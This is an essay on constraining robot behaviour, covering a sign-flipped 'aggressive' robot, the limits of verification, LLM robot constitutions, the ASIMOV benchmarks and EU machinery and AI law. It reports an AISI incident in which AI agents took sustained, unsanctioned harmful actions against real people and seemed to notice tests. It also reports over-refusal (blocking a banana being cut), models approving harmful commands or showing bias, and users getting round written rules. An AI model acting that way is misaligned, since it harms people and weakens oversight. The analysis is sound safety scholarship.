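A robot that can predict how to help a person can also predict how to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for a woman playing a guessing game, who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other acted as her assistant and had the answer.

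The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It worked out which button she was heading for from her direction of movement, and its software assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. For each of its five options, it predicted where both of them would end up and gave each a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 for somebody standing on the wrong button and almost 1 for somebody a metre from it. The assistant then chose the option with the highest score. The three experiments differed only in the line of code that determined whose score counted.

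| Version | Score it maximises | If she heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Hers | Does nothing | Points to the correct one, and she changes course |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes there itself and blocks her way | Goes to the correct one itself and ignores her |
| Aggressive | Hers, with a minus sign | Points to the wrong one, and she changes course | Does nothing |

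For example, when she is heading for the wrong button, her score is about 0.08 if the robot does nothing and almost 1 if it points to the correct one, so the ethical version points. With the minus sign, the scores become about −0.08 and almost −1, so the aggressive version does nothing and lets her lose.

Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is "hardly surprising". Reversing a sign would have had much the same effect on Samuel's checkers program. The new experiment is more worrying because the aggressive robot did its damage without force, just by pointing. This worked because its software predicted how she would respond to advice.

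"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" describes three ways a robot's ethical rules could be corrupted in real products. A dishonest manufacturer could hide harmful behaviour in a robot, although the risk of exposure and standards such as BS 8611 might discourage that. A user or technician could choose dangerous settings, so the paper recommends that robots have no adjustable ethics settings. Most seriously, an attacker could change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. The paper suggests encrypting the rules or making each robot verify them with a secure server, but acknowledges that determined hackers could steal the keys. It concludes that engineering alone cannot solve the problem and that laws and regulation are also needed.

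A designer also has to decide what the robot does if the server check fails. In the first version of the paper, by Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), the robot shuts down. In the 2018 version, it keeps working without its ethical rules. An attacker who can block the connection could immobilise every car in a city under the first design, or remove all their ethical rules under the second. If cars checked before each journey and refused to set off after a failure, they would at least avoid shutting down in traffic.

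Vanderelst and Winfield became more pessimistic about ethical robots. The 2016 version of their paper supported building them, and Winfield wrote in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that the benefits far outweighed the risks. By 2018 the two had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They argued that explicit ethical rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable because an attacker needs to change only a few of them.

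That seems too strong, since a hacker who controls a car's steering can cause harm without changing its ethical rules. But the experiments do show that the better a robot can predict people, the more harm a corrupted version can do. This is a reason to prefer simple limits where they are enough. A rule against moving after a collision doesn't require a model of anyone's preferences, and an attacker who deletes it is left with an ordinary car.

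### What a proof can and cannot guarantee

Rules can also fail because of mistakes in the code. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a precise requirement in every possible case. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the most popular method is model checking, in which software works through every state that a model of the program can reach and looks for one that breaks the requirement.

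ETHAN is a program that chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft. A separate planning system supplies the plans, labelled with any collisions they might cause and any Rules of the Air they would break. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that Louise Dennis and others used model checking to verify that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle only when every other option is worse.

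Model checking is more powerful than testing because it can cover every case, as a small invented example shows. Suppose there are three plans, each of which can have any combination of four labels. Each plan then has 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and the three together have 16³ = 4,096. A tester might try fifty of these. A model checker can go through them all, and if it finds no case where the program chooses a worse plan over a better one, that proves the program never does so in this example.

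Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, word the earlier result carefully, saying that the program never carries out a plan it "knows" to be unethical if it has an ethical one. The proof covers only what the program "knows", which here means the labels. If the planner labels a landing site as empty when a man is lying there, the program may choose that site and kill him without violating the theorem. Similarly, a proven rule against driving into pedestrians would not have helped in Tempe, because Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

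Such a proof is hard to extend to perception, because it needs an exact requirement and nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers can instead measure how often a learned classifier makes mistakes. If the classifier misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the robot will not apply its rule for avoiding pedestrians to that person, even if the rule has been proved correct.

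A proof also doesn't show that the rule is good. A model checker could equally prove that the aggressive assistant always misleads the woman. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a separate check, an "ethical Turing test" that compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

Verification can be very useful within these limits. The same 2025 paper describes how Dennis and others rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could examine. To verify that the robot always saves at least one of two people when it could save either, the checker would search for a counterexample. Since the robot failed in 14 of 33 runs, the checker would probably find one, and the designers would learn about the dithering before anyone was in danger.

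Recent work tries to prove more, and *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout a system's development. It also describes logics that combine obligation with time, so a requirement can cover a sequence of events. An engineer could use one to require that a taxi stay still after a possible collision until a human has checked, a rule the Cruise taxi lacked.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a learned estimate of risk with symbolic rules. The governor is meant to handle uncertain surroundings better than fixed rules alone while still giving formal guarantees. But those guarantees can be no more reliable than the learned estimate the rules rely on.

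Even when a machine has no sensors, a proof does not fully cover how it works in practice. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) presents 454 machine-checked theorems about software that can send or receive data only with authorisation. It states that the guarantee covers the formal model but not everything the real system depends on.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicts that machines that learn new ethical principles will also be hard to check, whether by proof or by testing. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, prefer written rules. They argue that people can trust a robot only if they know its principles and can predict how it will apply them, and that learned behaviour is hard to predict or explain. Written rules help, but they make a robot predictable only if its inputs are predictable too. Robot A followed the same written rules in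 all 33 runs, but it saved two robots in some runs, one in others and none in the rest.

### Sharkey's doubts and the replies

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviewed attempts to program robots to be good and attempts to train them, and was unimpressed by both, finding that each system worked only in a narrow setting. Robot A, for instance, could keep other robots out of a hole but could not help one that was running out of power. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles, and one of them was Winfield's own.

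Susan and Michael Anderson, who worked on medical ethics, developed software that learned from cases in which people had already decided what was right. It produced a principle for when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. The worker should do so if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a major benefit. The Andersons later used a similar system in a robot that decides whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal.

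Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison tried training a simulated agent with stories. They collected many people's stories about fetching a drug from a pharmacy and rewarded the agent for following the characters' steps. It learned to get the drug legitimately instead of stealing it. Sharkey pointed out that the researchers had chosen the scenario, decided what to reward, and tested only one situation.

She also objected to calling such machines "ethical", because the word suggests abilities they don't have and makes it easier to forget that people are responsible for them. In her view, Winfield's robots were about safety and the Andersons' system was about patient reminders. She suggested that morality in people and other mammals may depend on having a living body that feels pain and forms attachments. She concluded that people should keep robots out of jobs that need moral understanding, such as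 looking after children and old people, and perhaps even tending a bar, where the robot would have to decide whom to stop serving.

Winfield makes only a modest claim for his robot. He cites the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thinks any plausible moral theory must give some importance to consequences. A robot that takes account of consequences can therefore respond to one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't work out the right action overall. Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose its rules or justify what it does. His claim answers the complaint that the robot isn't ethical in any sense, but it is so modest that "safe" would describe the robot almost as well.

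Keith Miller and his co-authors set a higher standard, arguing that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can later reconsider them and reprogram itself to do better. Robot A could not do this because it kept no record of past rescues. But a robot that rewrites its own rules may no longer obey the ones that engineers have verified. If a machine could injure somebody, it seems better for people to study its record and change its rules.

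Wendell Wallach, a supporter of moral machines, argues that building and testing them will show engineers what the machines lack. Sharkey replies that developers have more reason to show off a system's strengths than to look for its limits, and that nobody needs to build a robot nanny to see that it is a bad idea. She is right about the nanny, but the trials with two robots support Wallach's argument, because they revealed a serious fault without causing harm and the developers published it.

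Sharkey's argument about biology is weaker. A robot, like a lift door, can stop before it hits somebody without feeling pain. If she is right, robots should not make difficult moral judgements, but they can still have limits that protect people.

Part of her case has also dated. She judged artificial systems against the psychologist Bertram Malle's list of requirements for moral competence, which includes a moral vocabulary, knowledge of norms and the ability to explain moral decisions, and found none that came close to meeting them. Chatbots can now discuss norms fluently and give reasons for their judgements. A robot bartender running on the same kind of model could probably explain why a drunk customer should not have another whisky, but it might still pour one if he insisted, or fail to notice that he was drunk.

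## Rules written in ordinary language for robots run by AI models

In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws were "in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this complaint in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* because it no longer holds. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, take English as input and now plan what some robots do.

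### From code to sentences

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SayCan, in which designers give the robot a list of actions it can perform, such as "find an apple" or "go to the table". The language model estimates how likely each action is to help with the user's request. A second estimate gives the likelihood that the robot can complete the action from where it is. The robot multiplies the two numbers and picks the action with the highest result.

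Suppose a guest who is allergic to peanuts asks a robot for a snack. The robot scores each option for usefulness and feasibility, neither of which measures harm, and picks the option with the higher product. With invented figures, peanuts might score 0.6 and 0.9, and crackers 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.54 and 0.40, so the robot brings the peanuts.

Before language models, a programmer who wanted to stop a robot serving peanuts to an allergic guest had to tell the software which foods contain peanuts and how to recognise them. Each further danger needed more code. Sermanet and colleagues describe other dangers, such as a soft toy on a hot stove, a wine glass carried on its side, and a knife pointed at somebody. They call avoiding such dangers "semantic safety", because it depends on what things are as well as where they are. If a language model controls the robot, the designer can write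 "do not serve guests food they are allergic to" above each request. The model has learned from text that satay sauce contains peanuts, so nobody has to list it.

A rule written above the request in a prompt is weaker than one written in code, though. In SayCan, it would lower the estimate for peanuts, perhaps from 0.6 to 0.01, but nothing guarantees how far the estimate would fall. In Arkin's governor, no advantage could outweigh a prohibition. A written rule is that strong only if a separate check can stop the action, and here that check is another language model's judgement.

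### Inventing dangerous scenes

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a list of such rules a robot constitution. They wanted to base the rules on everyday dangers instead of writing a few broad principles. Staging real dangers would have been unsafe, so they used AI models to generate examples.

The researchers started with frames from videos of everyday tasks, filmed by robots and by people wearing head cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that handles images as well as text, proposed a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw to the table. An image generator then redrew the picture with that change. Gemini wrote several contexts for the new picture. It also wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. For one picture, it wrote the rule "I shall never point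 a running chainsaw at any living being".

Whether an instruction is right depends on the context. An instruction to cut off a table leg with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the dishes.

The team's other main source was a US database of injuries treated in hospital emergency departments, with 338,265 cases from 2023. The reports are short. In one, a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. Gemini expanded such reports into scenes and paired them with actions that would make an injury more or less likely, such as forgetting the guard on a vegetable slicer. Constitutions with rules drawn only from the pictures also helped with questions about the hospital injuries.

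The resulting ASIMOV benchmark contains almost three million instructions. The team set aside 2,273 of them for evaluation, and people labelled 1,140 of those as desirable or undesirable.

This process generates far more rules than a robot can use. The most successful way to shorten the list was to consider each rule in turn and keep it only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. The team then had a language model amend the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which following a rule would go wrong and writing an amendment to deal with it. For instance, a robot that must never injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amendment requires it to minimise harm.

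### What 84.3% measures

In the test, a model reads a constitution, a description of the scene and an instruction, sometimes with a picture, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. Its score is the share of answers that match the human labels, and guessing would score about 50%.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions this way, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored each constitution under two conditions, first with the model working normally and then with the model told to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution strictly. The best result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores.

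| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules drawn from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
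| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, after two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules drawn from pictures, after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Amendment raised one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but it made Asimov's laws worse.

In normal conditions the winning constitution scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and the 32 unamended rules scored lower than no constitution. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model without a constitution, because it had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable. The constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. With 1,140 labelled instructions, a score can easily be two points too high or too low by chance, so the winner's lead over those three words is weak evidence that its extra 297,000 characters help a model that is working normally. They help much more when the model's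 values are reversed. Reversing the values is a reasonable test for a robot whose model somebody has tampered with, but it provides little evidence about ordinary use in a home.

The 84.3% figure comes from tests in which no robot moved, so it doesn't show how often a robot would behave safely. The questions concentrate on dangerous situations, but most of what a household robot does is routine, so its real error rate could be much lower. It could also be higher, because a real robot has to notice the danger for itself, in time, and then hold back.

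The score also gives equal weight to refusing a safe action and approving a dangerous one, though the second can do far more harm. In a live demonstration over video, the system correctly objected to using a knife on somebody's hand, but it also refused to let anyone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. Refusing to allow the banana to be cut would lower the score by the same amount as approving the use of the knife on the hand.

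Gemini had also written most of the questions and the rules before it answered, though people decided which answers were right. Sermanet and colleagues worried that questions written by a model might have hidden biases, so they wrote a smaller set by hand. In that set, the answer depends on the picture, as with the instruction "place finger under this".

### Short lists and long ones

A short constitution leaves most decisions to the model's judgement. One short constitution, which in effect told the robot to act as a good person would, scored 88.8% in normal conditions after one amendment, higher than the constitution that did best overall. Its score fell to 61.3% when the researchers reversed the model's values, because it relied on the model's idea of goodness. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" doesn't have this weakness, because even a malicious model can identify the fenced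 area.

Long lists have other problems. The winning constitution is 298,000 characters, about as long as a short novel, and the model would have to process all of it with every request. Sermanet and colleagues argue that people can read, check and edit a constitution, which they can't do with the numbers inside a neural network. That is an advantage when the rules fill a page or two, but few hospital managers would check a list this long. The 32 rules inspired by science fiction scored only two points less and are a twenty-fourth of the length, so they seem a much better choice. On the injury questions alone, a list of six rules scored 94.7%, against 89.7% for Gemini without a constitution.

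Specific rules can also be wrong for the place where the robot works. One generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. A clinic might want that, but it would make a delivery robot useless. A factory might require robots to freeze whenever people are near, while a hospital needs them to keep working around patients. Sermanet and colleagues therefore don't recommend any single constitution, and say theirs are for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

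### Newer tests and newer robots

The benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-2.0, has harder questions and adds video. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025 on it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting how a given action would change the risk, where the top score was 74%. Accuracy dropped by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 when they had to recognise a danger in a video instead of a description.

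The models did worst on rules about the limits of the robot's own body. Under a typical rule, the robot could lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both, but nothing heavier. The model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, it pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

In one example from Jindal and colleagues, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope with part of it glowing and smoking. Asked to point to what it was allowed to touch, a Google robotics model correctly identified the glowing part as dangerous but then pointed to it, having misread the request as one for forbidden objects. A later version, trained on 200 examples in which it had to list every object and mark it as allowed or forbidden, got this right and broke fewer rules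 overall than any of the major models. Some of these failures can therefore be fixed with little training once somebody has found them.

Google announced its current robot models on 30 July 2026. One model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans and talks to people, while another turns its plans into movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Parada says ER 2 is Google's safest robotics model so far in following safety constraints and noticing nearby people, but the announcement gives no scores.

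Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the robot models in healthcare, in transport, or anywhere else that a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A strict reading would exclude a humanoid robot carrying a pan of hot soup through a kitchen. The models can stop a robot when a person enters its working area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

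Independent figures are less reassuring. *LEASH*, a November 2026 paper, tested six models on a new benchmark for robots that plan for themselves and reported harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. The range is so wide that the choice of model may matter more than the wording of the rules.

Other researchers doubt that any such score could clear a robot for work. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient, because it tests a model and doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The response to danger came too late at Tempe, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that benchmarks still don't time a robot's whole response, from noticing a danger to stopping.

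### Discrimination and unlawful commands

A robot can also do wrong without causing a physical accident. Azeem and colleagues tested how a language model that controls a robot responds to information about a person's ethnicity, religion, disability or age. They gave two models unfinished sentences, such as one in which a security robot rates a person's risk as low, medium or high, and measured the probability of each ending.

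The models were GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both long out of date. Mistral gave a high probability to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks, and it chose disgust as the robot's facial expression towards Jewish, Muslim, Christian or Iraqi people. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. It predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" but not for a Romani person, although both words refer to the same people.

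Newer models may well do better on these sentences, but a better constitution wouldn't solve another problem the study exposes, which is that a constitution check covers only one instruction at a time. If a robot stands slightly further away from Jewish visitors than from others, each distance is harmless by itself, and no single check would find a violation. To find the pattern, someone has to compare how the robot treats many people. A simpler precaution is to keep information such as a visitor's religion from the model unless the task needs it.

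Azeem and colleagues also asked models to rate 31 harmful tasks, including blackmail, theft and taking away people's mobility aids. They counted a model as unsafe if it accepted even one, just as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in an early test. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*.

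By that standard, every constitution in the ASIMOV comparison would fail too. The standard is harsh for a machine that can be given any request in any words, since a tester can always try one more. But an average score can look good even when one answer among hundreds is terrible. Passing would not prove much either, because by the 3/n rule, a model that rejected all 31 tasks could still accept almost one in ten similar requests.

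### Judging an act and refraining from it

In all these question-and-answer tests, a model that gives the right answer passes. A robot also has to act on it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* calls the action "sustained" and "unsanctioned". AISI examined the causes in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When researchers asked the model about the act separately, it often said the act would be harmful. When they replayed the task, the model still carried out the act, and telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test made no difference. Newer models acted this way less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested,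 so it is hard to tell how much they had improved.

A plausible explanation for these agents' behaviour is that during a task the model chooses the next step towards its goal, and nothing makes it check whether that step is wrong. The agents were software without bodies, but models of the same kind now plan robots' movements. SayCan has the same gap, because it scores actions only for usefulness and feasibility. A high score on ASIMOV is therefore poor evidence of how a robot will behave during a task.

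The finding also suggests a remedy. If a model often recognises harm when asked, the robot's software could ask it before every action and block any action it judges harmful. Sermanet and colleagues propose doing this in a "safety brain", a separate, protected module between the planner and the body. They didn't build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign. The checking model caught all seven with some constitutions and five with none, although it also caught all seven without a constitution when the researchers had it reason first and told it that the scene was real. The separate check may therefore matter more than the list of rules. However, seven cases are very few, and all the commands were dangerous, so a module that blocked everything would also have had a perfect score.

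*LEASH* adds a layer of this kind to existing robots, with three gates that apply the same safety policy as the planner. Sharing one policy keeps the parts consistent, but a danger the policy omits may get past all of them. A check also takes time, and it can use only the information it receives. For example, "Put the bag on the chair" sounds harmless if nobody mentions that a baby is on it. Users can also deliberately get around written rules, as other researchers have shown with commercial robots.

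### Failing the task instead of breaking the rule

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist" AI that stays subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. In September 2026 Microsoft then published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and if it can't do a job within the rules, it must fail the job rather than work around them.

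Microsoft's draft code covers AI models in general, but it is easy to apply to a robot. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver linen to a ward but is not allowed to open the ward's locked door. It could wait until a nurse opens the door and follow her in, completing the delivery without technically breaking the rule. Under the code, it should instead bring the linen back and report that it failed, which no rule required of Asimov's robot Speedy.

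A failed delivery can cause harm. If the robot turns back with adrenaline meant for a patient in shock, she could die. Designers have to give a robot with such jobs a quick way to reach someone who can open the door, and this has to be in place before an emergency.

It can also be hard to tell a workaround from a good idea. Using a second, unlocked door is sensible if the first was locked because of a broken hinge, but dangerous if the ward is closed because of an infection. The rule about the locked door doesn't include the reason it is locked, so the robot would have to ask. Nobody knows yet how well models would follow the code, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

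## Legal limits on civilian robots

Most legal limits on civilian robots are product-safety rules, which are ethical constraints even if the word "ethics" never appears in them. Unlike compensation after an accident, a law can require precautions before a robot goes on sale. It also binds makers who would rather ignore it. Microsoft's code of conduct covers only its own models, so the company can rewrite or drop it at any time.

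### How a law reaches a machine

Legal limits on robots usually start from a hazard, such as a moving arm that can crush somebody. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires makers to design moving parts so that people cannot touch them in ways that cause accidents, or to fit guards or protective devices where a risk remains. It does not specify a safe speed or distance.

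Those numbers come from technical standards written by committees of engineers, companies and public bodies. Using a standard is normally voluntary, but if the European Commission has officially listed it, a machine that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A maker who takes another approach has to show that it is safe enough.

Makers check most machinery themselves, but an independent body must check some riskier categories. The maker signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. National authorities can inspect machines already on sale and have dangerous ones withdrawn or recalled.

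### One metre from a moving arm

One such standard lets a robot arm work without a fence if sensors continuously measure its distance from people and stop it before anyone gets too close. Engineers call this speed-and-separation monitoring. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for the minimum distance in a 2016 specification. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, took over most of that specification and has a compulsory annex on the separation distance. The formula can be written as

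S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + D_s + M

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards her. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and D_s is the distance it covers while stopping. M is a margin for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a woman walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that is moving towards her at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops in a further 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With a margin of 0.1 metres, the distance is

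S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.99 metres

The arm therefore has to start braking when she is about a metre away. She covers almost two thirds of that distance herself, so the arm's stopping time matters a great deal. If the arm moved at half the speed with the same braking force, it would stop in 0.15 seconds over less than 4 centimetres, and it would only have to start braking when she was 0.59 metres away.

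A related ISO standard covers safeguards around a fixed danger zone. The trade site Drives and Controls gives its formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where K is the speed of approach, T is the total time to stop, and the other two terms are allowances like M. With the same figures, this gives 0.74 metres. The result is 0.25 metres shorter because the formula leaves out the arm's own movement towards her.

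Neither formula depends on why the arm is moving. The monitor would stop the arm at the same distance whether the cause was a broken part, a badly stated goal, a learned shortcut or a hacker. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe monitoring by observer systems outside the robot, so an error in the robot's program need not affect them. A monitor also doesn't have to identify what it detects. If it stops for any unexpected object, it avoids classification errors like those in the Tempe crash, but it also stops for a dropped box.

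The method depends on the sensors. Under the Machinery Regulation, if part of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. A robot arm that keeps moving because a failed sensor still signals that the space is empty would break this rule.

The safe distance from a robot also depends on who is nearby. For a child running at 3 metres a second, it would be 1.55 metres instead of 0.99. ISO limits its 10218 series to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and assumes that the people inside are working adults. The series therefore did not cover the boy whom a humanoid robot kicked at an amusement park in Xinjiang.

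### Robots that fall when they stop

The emergency stop is one of the oldest limits on machines, and the Machinery Regulation still requires one on most of them. After a normal stop, the machine must also cut the power to its motors. This makes sense for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot falls if it loses power while standing, because its motors must constantly correct its balance.

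A falling robot can do serious damage. When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres a second (√(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pole's length). A robot whose joints went limp would probably crumple and land less hard, but it could still fall on someone standing a metre away, even if its separation monitor had worked perfectly.

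The regulation requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, and allows it to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. A humanoid could therefore stop more safely by kneeling before it switches off its motors. But kneeling needs working balance software, which may be what has failed when somebody presses the button.

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, makers of humanoids have no agreed figures for how a robot should fall or how far away people should stand. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the key safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

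Companies are already building safety features into their robots. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories that can repeatedly lift 50 pounds. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling makes the robot lower and steadier, so it is less dangerous if it loses power.

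But if kneeling took two seconds (a made-up figure), someone walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.36 metres while the robot reacted and knelt. The robot would have to notice her from further away than that, which is difficult at a blind corner.

A promotional video can't show how reliably it does so. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) makes this point about demonstrations generally, and expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, before the standards are ready. He also cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has gone wrong earlier in its decision-making. That is often true, but nobody can yet prevent all the earlier mistakes, which is a reason to have collision avoidance.

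### What Europe requires of machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under its special rules, control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine must be correctable at all times. It must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the maker must arrange for the data to be kept for a year.

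A machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A warehouse robot may therefore learn to stack boxes faster but not to reduce the distance it keeps from people.

Makers of autonomous mobile machines must also provide for a human supervisor. According to CEMA, the European farm machinery association, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Makers must also avoid designs that require operators to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. The operator of Uber's test car had the kind of job this rule is meant to prevent, although the regulation doesn't cover cars.

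The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that need an independent assessment. Two of them are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. A robot that learns to pick up boxes but relies on a conventional separation monitor to protect people doesn't need an independent assessment on these grounds.

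A monitor can't always catch what a robot's learned part does wrong, which weakens the case for concentrating the checking on the monitor. For example, a monitor that measures distance will stop an arm from hitting a guest, but not a robot from serving peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them.

The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is also unclear because the regulation doesn't define it, as Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out. It may cover only machines that continue learning after sale, or also those that stop learning before they are sold. Most learned systems in use are of the second kind, so the narrow reading would let many makers of learned person-detectors assess their own work.

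The regulation excludes cars, which have their own approval system, as well as weapons, machinery designed for military or police use, and research machines in temporary laboratory use. It also excludes many household appliances, which other product-safety laws cover, though lawyers could dispute whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes counts as a household appliance. Companies may display a robot that breaks the rules at a trade fair if a sign makes this clear, but they must protect spectators during demonstrations.

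### Human oversight, postponed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to effectively oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. The people overseeing a system must understand its limits, be aware that they may trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it.

These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026 to listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament had approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

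| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties under the AI Act for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products such as toys and medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent duties for AI in machinery, added to the Machinery Regulation |

Machinery has a separate row because the Omnibus also removed it from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, to spare makers two overlapping sets of requirements. The Commission must now add versions of the high-risk rules, including the one on human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation.

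Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out a trade union objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was to blame. Ståhl and Romani object that safeguards against this will be unsettled until August 2028, and that standards can't replace them because standards explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one.

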